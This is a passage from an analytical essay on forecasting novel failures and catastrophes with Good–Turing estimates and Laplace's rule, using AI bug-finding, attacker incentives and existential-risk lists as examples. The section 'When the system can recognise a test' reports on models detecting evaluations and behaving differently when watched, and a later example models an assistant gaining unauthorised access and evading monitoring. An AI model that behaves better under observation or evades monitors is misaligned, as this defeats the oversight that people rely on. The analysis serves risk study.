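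The case shows that a Good–Turing estimate for the fuzzers doesn't apply to a searcher that reads the code and works out which number of slices would trigger the bug. The estimate could still be right for the fuzzers, since the chance that a randomly altered video contains 65,536 slices may be negligible. Choosing lines of code as the kinds would make the estimate more misleading, because a line that has run five million times counts as thoroughly familiar.

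Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had reported similar cases two months earlier, in February, when an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found serious flaws in projects that had been fuzzed for years. The flaw in the image library CGIF could have survived even if tests had run every line and taken every branch. The one in the smart-card program OpenSC was in a line that fuzzers seldom reached because so many conditions had to hold first. For the document program GhostScript, the model tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but found nothing significant either way. It then read the history of past repairs and looked for places where the developers had left the same mistake. If the model had stopped after its first two methods, the low rate of discovery would have suggested that little was left to find.

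A better searcher can change the result even when the method looks the same. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects from a collection that Google fuzzes continuously. The two older models each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two least severe grades. Mythos Preview produced 595, and it also took complete control of ten fully updated programs, which neither older model had done.

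A new method doesn't always find much. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model Mythos found one vulnerability when it analysed 178,000 lines of curl's code. In a passage quoted by bubbles.town, Stenberg concludes that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence it was much better than earlier tools.

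He may be right about curl, which had already been through fuzzing, two well-known code analysers and several paid audits. If another method finds very little after so many different ones, that is fairly good evidence that serious flaws are now scarce. But FFmpeg had also been through fuzzing and human review, so nobody could have told from the amount of testing alone which project had more flaws left to find.

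These discoveries can't supply a new estimate either, because Anthropic steered the search. The researchers asked the model to rank files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and started with the most promising. They gave each copy of the model a different file to avoid finding the same bug repeatedly. They preferred memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify, and a final check removed minor bugs. If copies rarely find the same bug, nearly every bug is a singleton and f1/n is close to 1, whatever the state of the software.

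Estimates also need a record of unsuccessful attempts. Carlini and colleagues give one for the operating system OpenBSD, where a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight.

### Who reports AI failures?

People who look for failures in AI systems behave much more like greybox fuzzers than random samplers. Testers repeat a successful trick with small changes, and users try what they have read about in the news. Some organisations then discard the repeats. Each of these habits changes the company's log in a way we can calculate, even though the assistant stays the same.

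| What people do | Reports | Singletons | Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original log | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Testers reproduce each singleton once and log the result | 220 | 0 | 0% |
| News coverage brings 200 more reports of one familiar failure | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Staff keep only the first report of each kind | 60 | 60 | 100% |

The second row is the most dangerous because reproducing an unusual failure is good engineering practice. The company can avoid the error by marking follow-up tests and leaving them out of the count. The last row resembles a bug bounty that pays only for the first report of each flaw, or a newspaper that stops covering chatbots that invent refund policies after the first few cases.

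Like sorting errors, false reports can push the estimate up by adding false singletons. According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, Stenberg was complaining at the start of 2026 about worthless bug reports written with AI.

Failures that nobody reports are harder to correct for. Suppose 40% of the assistant's failures are of kinds that customers notice and report, and 60% are of kinds they never recognise, such as plausible but wrong medical advice. Even if the 10% estimate is right for the next report, the chance that the next failure is of a kind absent from the log is 60% plus a tenth of 40%, or 64%. Collecting more reports would not reveal the difference, because they would all come from the same 40%.

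Public lists of incidents are selective in other ways too. Of the 14 agent incidents in the Associated Press timeline, eight began in security tests in which companies had told their models to break into computer systems, which helps explain why most of the list consists of break-ins. An incident also had to leave traces, somebody had to examine them, and in most cases a company had to be willing to admit what it found. Anthropic discovered its January incident only when it reviewed its old tests. A developer that never does such a review will have a shorter list, even if its model is worse.

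If companies start to review more of their records, new kinds of incident could quickly appear on a public list without any change in the agents. Fewer could appear if fear of lawsuits makes companies disclose less. A forecast based on the list is therefore partly a forecast of what companies will choose to examine and publish. A journalist or a regulator's press office may want that forecast, but it doesn't give the chance that an AI system will do something new.

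The company could do better with its own assistant by having reviewers read randomly chosen conversations. This would be close to blackbox fuzzing of ordinary use, and the reviewers might also recognise failures that customers miss. If one conversation in 500 contains a failure, collecting 200 failures means reading about 100,000 conversations, which is expensive but possible, especially with software to help. The result would apply to ordinary customers and to failures that the reviewers can recognise. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, although someone trying to cause it might succeed on the first day.

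## What if the source of novelty chooses its moves?

Someone who wants the assistant to fail doesn't have to wait for a rare conversation. The testers and customers who filled the company's log also chose where to look, and their choices could cause adaptive bias, but they had no reason to prefer kinds of failure that the log lacked. An attacker may have that reason, because if the company blocks the 60 known kinds, a 61st is more useful to him than any of them.

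Suppose the attacker knows what the log contains, can find a kind of attack that isn't in it, and gains more by using it than by repeating an old one. The chance that his attack is of a new kind is then close to 100%, although f1/n is still 10%. The estimate is also no longer an upper limit on the probability of a specific new kind of attack. If the attacker wants a forged signature, we can't infer from the 10% how likely he is to produce one.

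The company can at least roughly correct for a tester's habits by recording what she tried. The same correction may fail against an attacker because he can react to it. If the staff learn that he favours refund tricks and block them, he has a reason to try something else.

### A small game

Suppose an attacker gains £20,000 from a successful attack. He can repeat a known kind at no cost, but the company blocks 90% of known attacks. Or he can pay to find a new kind, which always succeeds. Repeating a known kind is worth £2,000 on average, and a new kind is worth £20,000 minus the cost of finding it, so searching pays if it costs less than £18,000. In general, if G is the gain, c the cost of searching and d the share of known attacks that the company blocks, he searches when

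G − c > (1 − d)·G, which means c < d·G.

If searching costs £5,000, every attack is of a new kind. If it costs £19,000, none is.

With many attackers, the cost will vary. The table assumes that it is spread evenly between zero and £100,000.

| Situation | Searching pays below | Attacks of a new kind | Good–Turing from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company blocks 90% of known attacks | £18,000 | 18% | 10% |
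| The company blocks 50% | £10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| The company blocks none | £0 | 0% | 10% |
| It blocks 90% and the gain doubles | £36,000 | 36% | 10% |
| It blocks 90% and a new tool halves every attacker's cost | £18,000 | 36% | 10% |

The log is the same in every row, and its estimate is right in the second row only by coincidence.

Blocking known attacks raises the share of attacks that are new, but it is still worthwhile. Every attack succeeds if the company blocks nothing, but only about 26% succeed if it blocks 90% of known attacks, because the 18% that are new and a tenth of the rest get through. So a rise in the share of new attacks can mean the defence is working.

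The company may also react to the attacker. Suppose it can run a daily check that costs £1,000 and stops every known kind of attack but no new one. A successful attack takes £20,000 from the company, and searching for a new kind costs the attacker £5,000. If he always used new kinds, the company would stop paying for the check. He could then return to the old kinds for free, and the company would start checking again. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when the company checks on 25% of days and the attacker uses a new kind 95% of the time. If the check cost £4,000, he would use a new kind 80% of the time. The attacker's search cost determines how often the company checks. It affects the chance of novelty only if it exceeds £20,000, when he stops searching.

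*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to bug hunters, who search for software flaws in return for rewards. Its equations have no exact solution, so its results are numerical. The hunters' shares of first discoveries add up to slightly more than one because the model leaves out part of each hunter's own effort. According to the paper, this doesn't change the direction of any conclusion. That may be good enough for choosing a policy, but shares that sum to more than one can't serve as coherent credences.

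### Do attackers have habits?

A defender of novelty-sampling models could reply that few real attackers study a log and plan around it. Most repeat what has worked before, and a large population of attackers may produce regular statistics even if some are cunning.

The history of the method gives this reply some support. Orlitsky told the National Academies workshop that Good and Turing developed their formula to help guess passwords that the Germans had taken from a large book. The Germans were opponents, but they presumably didn't know that anyone was counting their choices, so they had no reason to change them. Orlitsky's apparent success in forecasting terrorist attacks is stronger support, since terrorists do respond to defences, but the proceedings don't report how large the error was.

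But those forecasts used past data, so nobody could act on them. If the police had moved officers to the cities with the highest forecasts, the attackers might have gone elsewhere. At the same workshop, David Aldous, a member of the planning committee, objected that these methods treat the data as unstructured, although the cities that terrorists attack do have structure. Another participant, Barrett, said the calculations need to be repeated because systems keep evolving. Orlitsky added that the methods do not work in some cases involving competition.

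### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Software vulnerabilities allow a larger test of the reply. If people search for flaws in stable ways, the share of flaws that two parties find independently should stay about the same from year to year.

In 2017 two studies tried to measure this share. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. According to CyberScoop, the chance that someone else would find and disclose a given flaw was 5.7% a year. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, but according to The Intercept (2017), a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or more. The 5.7% excludes any rivals who found the same flaw and kept it secret, whom a defender most needs to know about.

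Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records of 2,679 mostly serious vulnerabilities and found that 12.7% had been reported by more than one party. The rate was 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, 10.8% for the browser Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the operating system Android. The yearly rates for the three larger programs were not very stable, ranging from 4.4% to 23.3% from 2010 onwards. The records also miss some rediscoveries. Two parties found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but the project credits only one. People have little reason to report a flaw again once a repair is available, so programs whose developers repair flaws quickly will tend to show less rediscovery.

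*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), a later study, supports the reply better. It draws on 25,358 reports from 2008 to 2022 about Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. There were about 18 duplicates for every 100 original reports, with a standard deviation of only about five points from year to year. A forecaster who relied on past rates would usually have done fairly well.

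But most of those reports came from people who wanted the flaws repaired. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited, and these differed significantly from the ones that outside bug hunters reported. All the exploited Chromium flaws were in the stable releases that ordinary people use, compared with 79% of the outside reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with about 26% of the outside reports. The researchers acknowledge that 55 cases are too few for firm conclusions. Still, the differences are what we would expect if attackers choose their targets by what they can gain, and they mean that we can't infer attackers' habits from regular habits among bug hunters.

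There is some evidence that attackers are regular too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports figures from the security company VulnCheck. Of the vulnerabilities VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026, 23% showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they were published, compared with 29% in 2025. This share approximates how often an attack comes without public warning, which defenders want to know. A forecaster who expected 29% again would have been six points too high. However, the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the list fell from 120 days to 80, so not every measure was stable. The list also can include only attacks that somebody noticed.

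### New tools can change the habits

Most of these figures predate the use of AI models to search code. By May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, was complaining of "enormous duplication" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools (quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026). The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, writing as greg k-h (2026), said that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to repair it. Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing program Samba were reported more than once. That is well above the 2017 figure of 12.7%, though it is an informal estimate for different software.

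Other results seem to contradict this. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo had three AI models search the same code. Of the 121 potential flaws they found, one was found by all three models, 20 by two, and 100 by only one. If each find by a model counts as one draw, there were 143 draws and 100 singletons, so f1/n is 70%.

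Both can be true if people who use the same model find the same flaws and different models find different ones. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), which gave three models three attempts at each of six known flaws, helps explain why. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. Most attempts failed, but if every attempt has a 28% chance of finding a flaw, as GPT-5.5's results suggest, someone who finds it can be about 95% sure that at least one of nine other people who each try once with the same model will find it too.

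The overlap also depends on how researchers measure it. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß 2026) compared a fuzzer and an AI system that Google uses on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and the AI system 45, with a 25% overlap. Groß thought this method tended to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments put it at about 60%.

Widespread duplication would also change the attackers' incentives. If flaws found with a popular model reach the developers within days, an attacker who wants a flaw that stays secret has a reason to search another way. A forecaster who learned the attackers' habits while that model was new could then be wrong about what they do next.

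### When the system can recognise a test

Sometimes the AI system itself behaves like the opponent. If it can tell tests from real use and acts differently in each, test results are no longer samples of its behaviour in real use. This can happen without any plan to deceive. A system may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that a simulated action will have no consequences, so tests can overstate or understate how well it behaves in real use.

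In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and computer tasks came from tests or from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Li and colleagues also review a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which scores reached 83% overall and 95% on tasks a model carries out as an agent.

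These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked. It is less clear how often they think about being tested without a prompt. Li and colleagues' review reports that Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of some test runs, and that Anthropic saw such remarks rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act on this recognition, but they cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its behaviour on safety tests.

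Suppose the company runs 200 tests, and its assistant recognises 180 of them and behaves perfectly in those. In the other 20 it behaves as it would with a customer. If a serious failure occurs in 5% of real conversations, 200 unrecognised tests would have only a 0.004% chance of missing it. With 20 unrecognised tests, the chance is 36%. If the assistant recognises every test, the chance is 100%, and running more tests of the same sort won't reduce it.

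Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish how recognisable their tests are alongside the results. This would help readers judge how much to trust a result but wouldn't let them correct it, because a model that recognises 90% of tests may change its behaviour in all of those or in none. To get a frequency that applies to customers, the company would again have to read a random sample of real conversations, which works only if the assistant doesn't behave differently when it expects someone to read them.

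### Counting or modelling incentives?

Frequencies are still usable when many people act separately and hardly any of them would change their plans because of the count. Chromium's record was a reasonable basis for forecasting the next year's duplicate reports, at least until AI tools became popular. Anyone using such a record should check that the rate has been steady and that the forecast won't lead anyone to change the defences.

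A model of incentives is needed when a single capable opponent could do most of the harm, when the company is about to block the known attacks, or when the cost of searching has just fallen. That cost can sometimes be measured. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, GPT-5.5's 18 attempts cost about $61, or $12 for each successful rediscovery, and Claude Opus 4.7's single success cost $88. Finding an unknown flaw would presumably cost more, and an attacker's gains are much harder to observe. In the game with one attacker, raising the cost from £5,000 to £19,000 cut the chance of novelty from 100% to 0%. A company that knows the cost only roughly can therefore predict which way a change will push the attacker, but it can't put a precise probability on what he will do.

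Most companies probably face both habitual users and strategic attackers. Suppose the log's 10% is right for ordinary reports, and a fraction s of future reports will come from attackers who always use a new kind. The chance that a future report is of a new kind is then 10% + 90% × s. If s is 5%, that chance is 14.5%, and attackers account for about a third of the new kinds, probably including some of the most harmful. The staff could estimate s by checking what share of past reports came from deliberate attacks, but s could change as soon as a new tool made searching easier or the company gave the assistant access to something worth stealing.

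## What can be said when no catastrophe has yet occurred?

An attacker's new trick may be a nuisance or a disaster, and the Good–Turing estimate ignores the difference. A forecast of disaster therefore needs a second number:

P(new and catastrophic) = P(new) × P(catastrophic given new).

Suppose none of the 60 kinds in the log was catastrophic. Good–Turing gives 10% for the first factor. Laplace's rule of succession can supply the second. With two possible outcomes, catastrophic or not, and no catastrophe among 60 kinds, it gives (0 + 1)/(60 + 2), or 1/62. The product is 0.10 × 1/62, about 0.16%, or one report in 620.

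Good–Toulmin predicts about 20 new kinds in the next 200 reports. Laplace's rule gives the first of them a 61/62 chance of not being catastrophic, the next 62/63, and so on up to 80/81. The product of these twenty fractions is 61/81, or about 75%. That leaves about a 25% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 200 reports, even though the log so far contains none.

### Where the second factor comes from

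Most of the 1/62 comes from Laplace's starting point. Before any kind has appeared, his rule gives a 1/2 chance that the first will be catastrophic. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, also begins at 1/2 but changes faster with evidence. After 60 harmless kinds it gives 0.5/61, or 0.8%. Someone who starts at one in a million, and gives that belief the weight of a single observation, ends at one in 61 million. The 60 harmless kinds divide the starting figure, which was set before the staff opened the log, by 31 under Laplace's rule and by 61 in the other two cases.

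The product also changes with the taxonomy. If a failure's kind determines its severity, a kind that has been harmless so far can't produce a catastrophe. Report 201 can then be catastrophic only if it is of a new kind, whichever taxonomy the staff use, so all four rows of the table are about the same event.

| Taxonomy of the 200 reports | Kinds | P(new) | P(catastrophic given new) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
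| Each singleton merged into a kind seen seven times | 40 | 0% | 1/42 | 0% |
| The staff's own | 60 | 10% | 1/62 | 0.16% |
| Each kind seen twice split in two | 80 | 30% | 1/82 | 0.37% |
| Every report its own kind | 200 | 100% | 1/202 | 0.50% |

A coherent person can accept different chances of a new kind under different taxonomies, but not four different chances of one catastrophe. If she trusts the 0.16%, she has to lower the second factor for the 80-kind taxonomy to about 0.54%, since 30% × 0.54% also comes to 0.16%. But then she is starting from a judgement about catastrophe that the counts were supposed to provide.

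The assumption about severity is doubtful because familiar kinds of failure can also be catastrophic. For example, an assistant known to delete files could delete a hospital's only copy of its records. If one in 1,000 reports of familiar kinds were catastrophic, those kinds would add 0.09 percentage points (90% × 0.1%) to the forecast. Laplace's rule also treats the next new kind as similar to the 60 old ones. It could be more harmful, because attackers look for harmful failures, or less harmful, because engineers may already have blocked the ones they feared most.

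### When did the count begin?

The same rule can forecast a catastrophe for the whole world if years replace kinds. After n years without one, the chance that the next m years also pass without one is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

so the chance of at least one catastrophe is m/(n + m + 1). To use this, someone has to decide when the count began.

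| Start of the count | Years without an AI catastrophe | Next decade, Laplace | Next decade, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early humans, roughly 200,000 years ago | 200,000 | 0.005% | 0.0025% |
| 1950, Turing's paper on machine intelligence | 76 | 11.5% | 6% |
| 2012, the breakthrough of deep neural networks | 14 | 40% | 23% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 67% | 45% |

The choice of time unit hardly matters. Counting in months instead of years changes the 11.5% to 11.6% and the 67% to 71%. Switching to the Jeffreys prior matters more, but less than moving the start year from 1950 to 2022.

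Starting in 1950 provides more data, but it counts decades in which no computer program could have caused a catastrophe. Those decades are no more reassuring than the absence of plane crashes before planes existed. Starting in 2022 excludes them but leaves almost no data, so the 67% comes mostly from Laplace's prior. One could also argue that the systems capable of causing a catastrophe don't exist yet, in which case n is zero and the rule gives 10/11, or 91%, for the first decade after they arrive.

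Laplace's rule also assumes that a catastrophe can happen, since m/(n + m + 1) approaches 100% as the forecast period gets longer. Suppose someone gives equal credence to Laplace's assumptions and to the view that AI can't cause a catastrophe. Seventy-six years without a catastrophe had a probability of 1/77 under Laplace's assumptions and were certain under the other view, so the credence that a catastrophe is possible falls to 1/78. The forecast for the next decade then falls from 11.5% to 0.15%. If we count from 2022 instead, the forecast falls from 67% to 11%.

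### An urn of inventions

One could try the same calculation on a well-known metaphor for technological risk. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom says this is because we have "just been lucky", not because of wise policy.

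He supports this with a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. Building one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He imagines that physicists had instead found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A ban on research would only have delayed the spread of the secret, and sooner or later somebody would have started destroying cities. The physicists could not have known before they did the work which kind of ball they would draw.

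Bostrom doesn't give a probability that the urn holds a black ball. He considers the question open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the urn holds none. Laplace's rule can give a probability of catastrophe in the next century, but only after someone has chosen how to count the trials.

| One draw is | Chance of a black ball in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| A year since the start of farming, about 10,000 years ago | 1% |
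| A year since 1750 | 27% |
| A fixed amount of output, in an economy that has always grown by 3% a year | 95% |

The last figure is so high because such an economy would produce about 18 times as much in the next century as in all its earlier history. Measured by output, the period without a catastrophe is therefore very short compared with what is to come. People who find the 1% reassuring are assuming that invention is no faster now than it was in the Bronze Age. But the 95% is calculated only from Laplace's prior and a growth rate, without facts about any invention, so it isn't a finding about technology either.

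In the urn model, each ball also has a fixed colour. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a response to Bostrom, objects that his conclusion depends on how we interpret the urn, and that the usual interpretation makes the colours random and independent. Vaccines, for example, make a later discovery about viruses less dangerous. Bostrom himself writes that a protective technology can close a vulnerability. His hypothesis applies only to a world with limited policing, limited global governance and a few people willing to destroy civilisation, so the same invention could be black in one political order and grey in another.

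Even the number of black balls so far depends on whose history we use. Bostrom notes that European ships and weapons were a black ball for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and that the technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped wipe out the Neanderthals. He doesn't count these cases because the victims had not invented the technologies. That exclusion removes the most relevant cases for someone who worries that AI systems will act as a rival species.

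### What the scientists of 1930 missed

Toby Ord's imaginary list from 1930 suggests looking at how people discover risks instead of waiting for catastrophes. His own estimates for the next hundred years, which *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reproduces, include 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. An asteroid or comet gets 1 in 1,000,000. The specific hazards he lists add up to about 14%. More than 99% of that comes from the four that scientists in 1930 did not recognise as threats. (Someone had proposed man-made global warming in 1896, but few people treated it as a risk until the 1980s.)

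In his essay, Michael Dickens extrapolates from a trend in risk estimates. They are lowest for natural hazards, which have always been with us, higher for twentieth-century technologies, and highest for technologies that don't yet exist. If the trend continues, the risks nobody has thought of may be worse than any of these. Some may already be possible, as nuclear winter was before scientists described it in the early 1980s, since nuclear weapons had existed from 1945. Dickens finds the argument compelling on its own terms but says he is no more than 50% confident in it.

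Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks can't be a literal extrapolation from the past. If today's list of risks also covered less than 1% of the total, the total would be far above 100%. His figure implies that the list covers about four-fifths. He told an interviewer that he didn't go higher mainly because he expects people to protect themselves better by the time new dangers appear. That expectation is reasonable, but it is a judgment about politics and isn't estimated from how past risks were discovered.

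The same comparison can be made for Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's list, which puts "unknown consequences" at 0.1%. Their estimates for nuclear war, extreme climate change, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, synthetic biology and nanotechnology add up to 0.03%, so without AI the named risks would make up less than a quarter of the total. Their estimate for AI ranges from 0% to 10%, and at the top of that range the named risks make up 99%. According to Vice, they argue that risks that look extremely unlikely individually can add up, and their examples include an irresistibly addictive video game and hostile aliens. It would take a thousand such scenarios at one in a million each to reach 0.1%, and nobody has listed that many.

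A novelty-sampling model can't improve on these judgements, because none of the listed risks has ever happened on the relevant scale. The draws are ideas for catastrophes, each recorded as new once. If every idea counts as a singleton, f1/n is 1. Dickens also ran into the problem of kinds when he tried to write a complete taxonomy of existential risks. He gave up after about a dozen categories, one of which was extinction through a global loss of the motivation to reproduce, by which point the categories were too numerous to be convenient and still too vague to assess. A commenter on the essay took the opposite approach, suggesting that Ord's categories are broad enough that few risks fall outside them. With categories that broad, an AI catastrophe by a mechanism nobody has imagined would still be of a familiar kind.

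The pattern may also come from our ignorance rather than from technology. Ord pointed out that an asteroid strike might seem a very plausible way to go extinct until one remembers that humans have lasted 2,000 centuries without one. Newer hazards have no such record to lower their estimates. Laplace's rule has the same effect, making newer hazards look worse even if all are equally dangerous. It gives a hazard that has existed for 2,000 centuries without striking a 0.05% chance of striking in the next one, compared with 33% for a hazard that has existed for one century without striking and 50% for a brand-new one.

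Dickens is not persuaded by this reply. He argues that there is direct evidence for some recent risks, since the United States and the Soviet Union nearly started a nuclear war more than once. His argument works for nuclear weapons but not for unidentified risks, which have no near misses that anyone could recognise. So the reply weakens the extrapolation considerably but doesn't show that unknown risks are small.

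### Harmless inventions, counted three ways

A forecaster could look for a better reference class than years or ideas. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried several for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). His headline range for the probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The range shows how much his estimate changes when he combines and interprets the same reference classes in different ways. It is not a confidence interval or a spread of expert opinion. Separately, he gives a range of 5% to 60% for the share of humanity's current resources that AGI would control.

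One of his reference classes is earlier inventions that people could reasonably have feared would cause extinction. None of these n inventions did, so the Jeffreys prior gives the next one a 1/(2n + 2) chance of causing extinction. He counted the inventions in three ways.

| Method of counting | Harmless cases implied | Chance of extinction within ten years of the next such invention |
|---|---|---|
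| Individual threatening inventions | about 91 | 0.5% |
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | about 10 | 4.5% |
| Past inventions, using the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening | 7 or 8 | 5.9% |

All three methods use the same history, which contains no extinctions. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the estimates therefore depend heavily on the prior, and suggests treating them as upper bounds.

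He also computes an upper limit on the chance of extinction per invention without using a prior. If each of ten threatening inventions had had a 37% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving them all. With 91 inventions, a rate of about 5% gives the same chance of survival. Humanity's survival is therefore strong evidence against rates above 37% or 5%, depending on the number of inventions, but hardly any evidence against much lower rates. Even a 5% chance of extinction from one invention would be appalling, so the limit offers little reassurance.

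### A record that only survivors can read

Even this limit depends on treating survival as ordinary evidence. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers, such as very large asteroid impacts, because nobody alive to make the estimate can have one in their own past.

Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where extinction has a 10% chance each century, and 1,000 safe ones, where the chance is 0.1%. After ten centuries, about 349 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safe ones still have inhabitants, and all 1,339 have a history without extinction. If an inhabitant calculates the probability of such a history given that someone is alive to observe it, she gets 100% for both types of planet. On this reasoning, her planet's history is no evidence that it is safe.

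She could instead start from the probabilities she had before she learned that her planet had survived. Survival was then 2.8 times as probable on a safe planet as on a dangerous one. If she started with equal credence in each, learning that her planet survived should raise her credence that it is safe to 74%, which is also the share of inhabited planets that are safe. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) rejects the claim that the missing histories bias estimates from the historical record. Whether Thomas is right depends on how we should treat our own existence as evidence, which philosophers haven't settled.

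An earlier attempt avoided human history. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom considered events that could destroy the Earth or even the observable universe. They used the Earth's formation date instead of its long survival, reasoning that observers would tend to live on early planets if such catastrophes were common. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that Tegmark and Bostrom's assumptions don't support this conclusion for events that destroy single planets. If the catastrophe rate is constant, early and late planets face the same danger during the time intelligent life takes to evolve. A higher rate reduces the number of surviving planets in both groups by the same proportion, so the survivors' formation dates can't reveal the rate.

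The dispute matters less for most AI catastrophes than for extinction. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than 50% for over a decade. Billions of people would survive such an event and could record it. The lack of any such record is therefore ordinary evidence, though for AI it covers only a few relevant years.

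### Two theories and the same quiet years

Another objection is that those years may not be evidence at all, even setting survivorship aside. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it given the available evidence. This is close to requiring that a grounded credence stay similar under equally defensible choices. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, although no human has seen one, because rival models move towards the same figure as they take in observations of orbits. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical.

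Suppose one theory gives an 80% chance of catastrophe once AI systems surpass people at almost everything, and another gives 2%. Both predict no catastrophe before then, so another year without one is equally probable under each theory. The likelihood ratio (the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other) is therefore 1. Someone who considered the two theories equally likely would have an overall credence of 41% that catastrophe will occur once AI systems reach that level, and the additional year would not change it.

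To explain where the starting credences come from, the essay then compares worldviews to programming languages. Each extra bit a language needs to express a theory halves that theory's prior probability. Suppose one forecaster's language expresses the high-risk theory in ten fewer bits than the low-risk one, and another's does the reverse. Their prior odds are 1,024 to 1 in opposite directions. Even though each forecaster averages over both theories, their overall credences in catastrophe are 79.9% and 2.1%.

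Two forecasters who disagree may still disagree after seeing the same new evidence. In the essay's example, a model finds a large number of previously unknown software flaws. One forecaster may see this as proof that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while the other may see it as a warning that will prompt governments to act in time. The flaws that Mythos Preview found in 2026 could be interpreted either way.

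The claim that quiet years can never separate the theories is less convincing. Suppose the first theory instead gives a 5% chance of catastrophe every year and the second gives 0.1%. After ten quiet years, the likelihood ratio of the first to the second is about 0.6, and a forecaster who started with equal credence in both lowers her credence in the first to about 38%. A theory that predicts catastrophe soon after AI surpasses people would also lose support if AI surpassed people and decades passed safely. The essay's claim that even a thousand safe years would leave the priors unchanged holds only for theories that always place the danger further in the future. The programming languages show how far two people could disagree, but not that sensible people have to start at 1,024 to 1.

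Its other argument concerns the definition of an existential catastrophe, which some people take to be the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody can confirm after any finite time that a loss is permanent, because humanity might still recover, so any practical test will misclassify some futures. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing an event with a deadline. For example, anyone with reliable statistics could check a decade later whether Bostrom's threshold had been met. But this no longer answers the original question, since civilisation could recover from such a disaster or could lose its potential without one.

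### Precursors, near misses and mechanisms

The essay proposes that rival forecasters find a precursor, an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and agree in advance what its appearance would mean. Its example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. If one theory predicts such events every few years and the other predicts none, a decade of observation can distinguish between them.

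Precursors can also make better use of the company's log. Suppose a catastrophe requires the assistant to gain access it shouldn't have, then evade monitoring, and then do damage that nobody can reverse. Of the 200 reports, 10 reached the first stage, 2 of those reached the second, and neither of those reached the third. Laplace's rule gives 1/4 for the last step, so the chance per report is

10/200 × 2/10 × 1/4 = 0.25%.

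The estimate of 1/4 comes mostly from the prior, as the 1/62 did. But even if the last step were certain, the product would be 1%, or about 3% after a generous allowance for sampling error. This upper limit is based on events the staff have seen, and a pessimist and an optimist can both accept it. It applies only to catastrophes that pass through those stages, and only if future reports resemble past ones.

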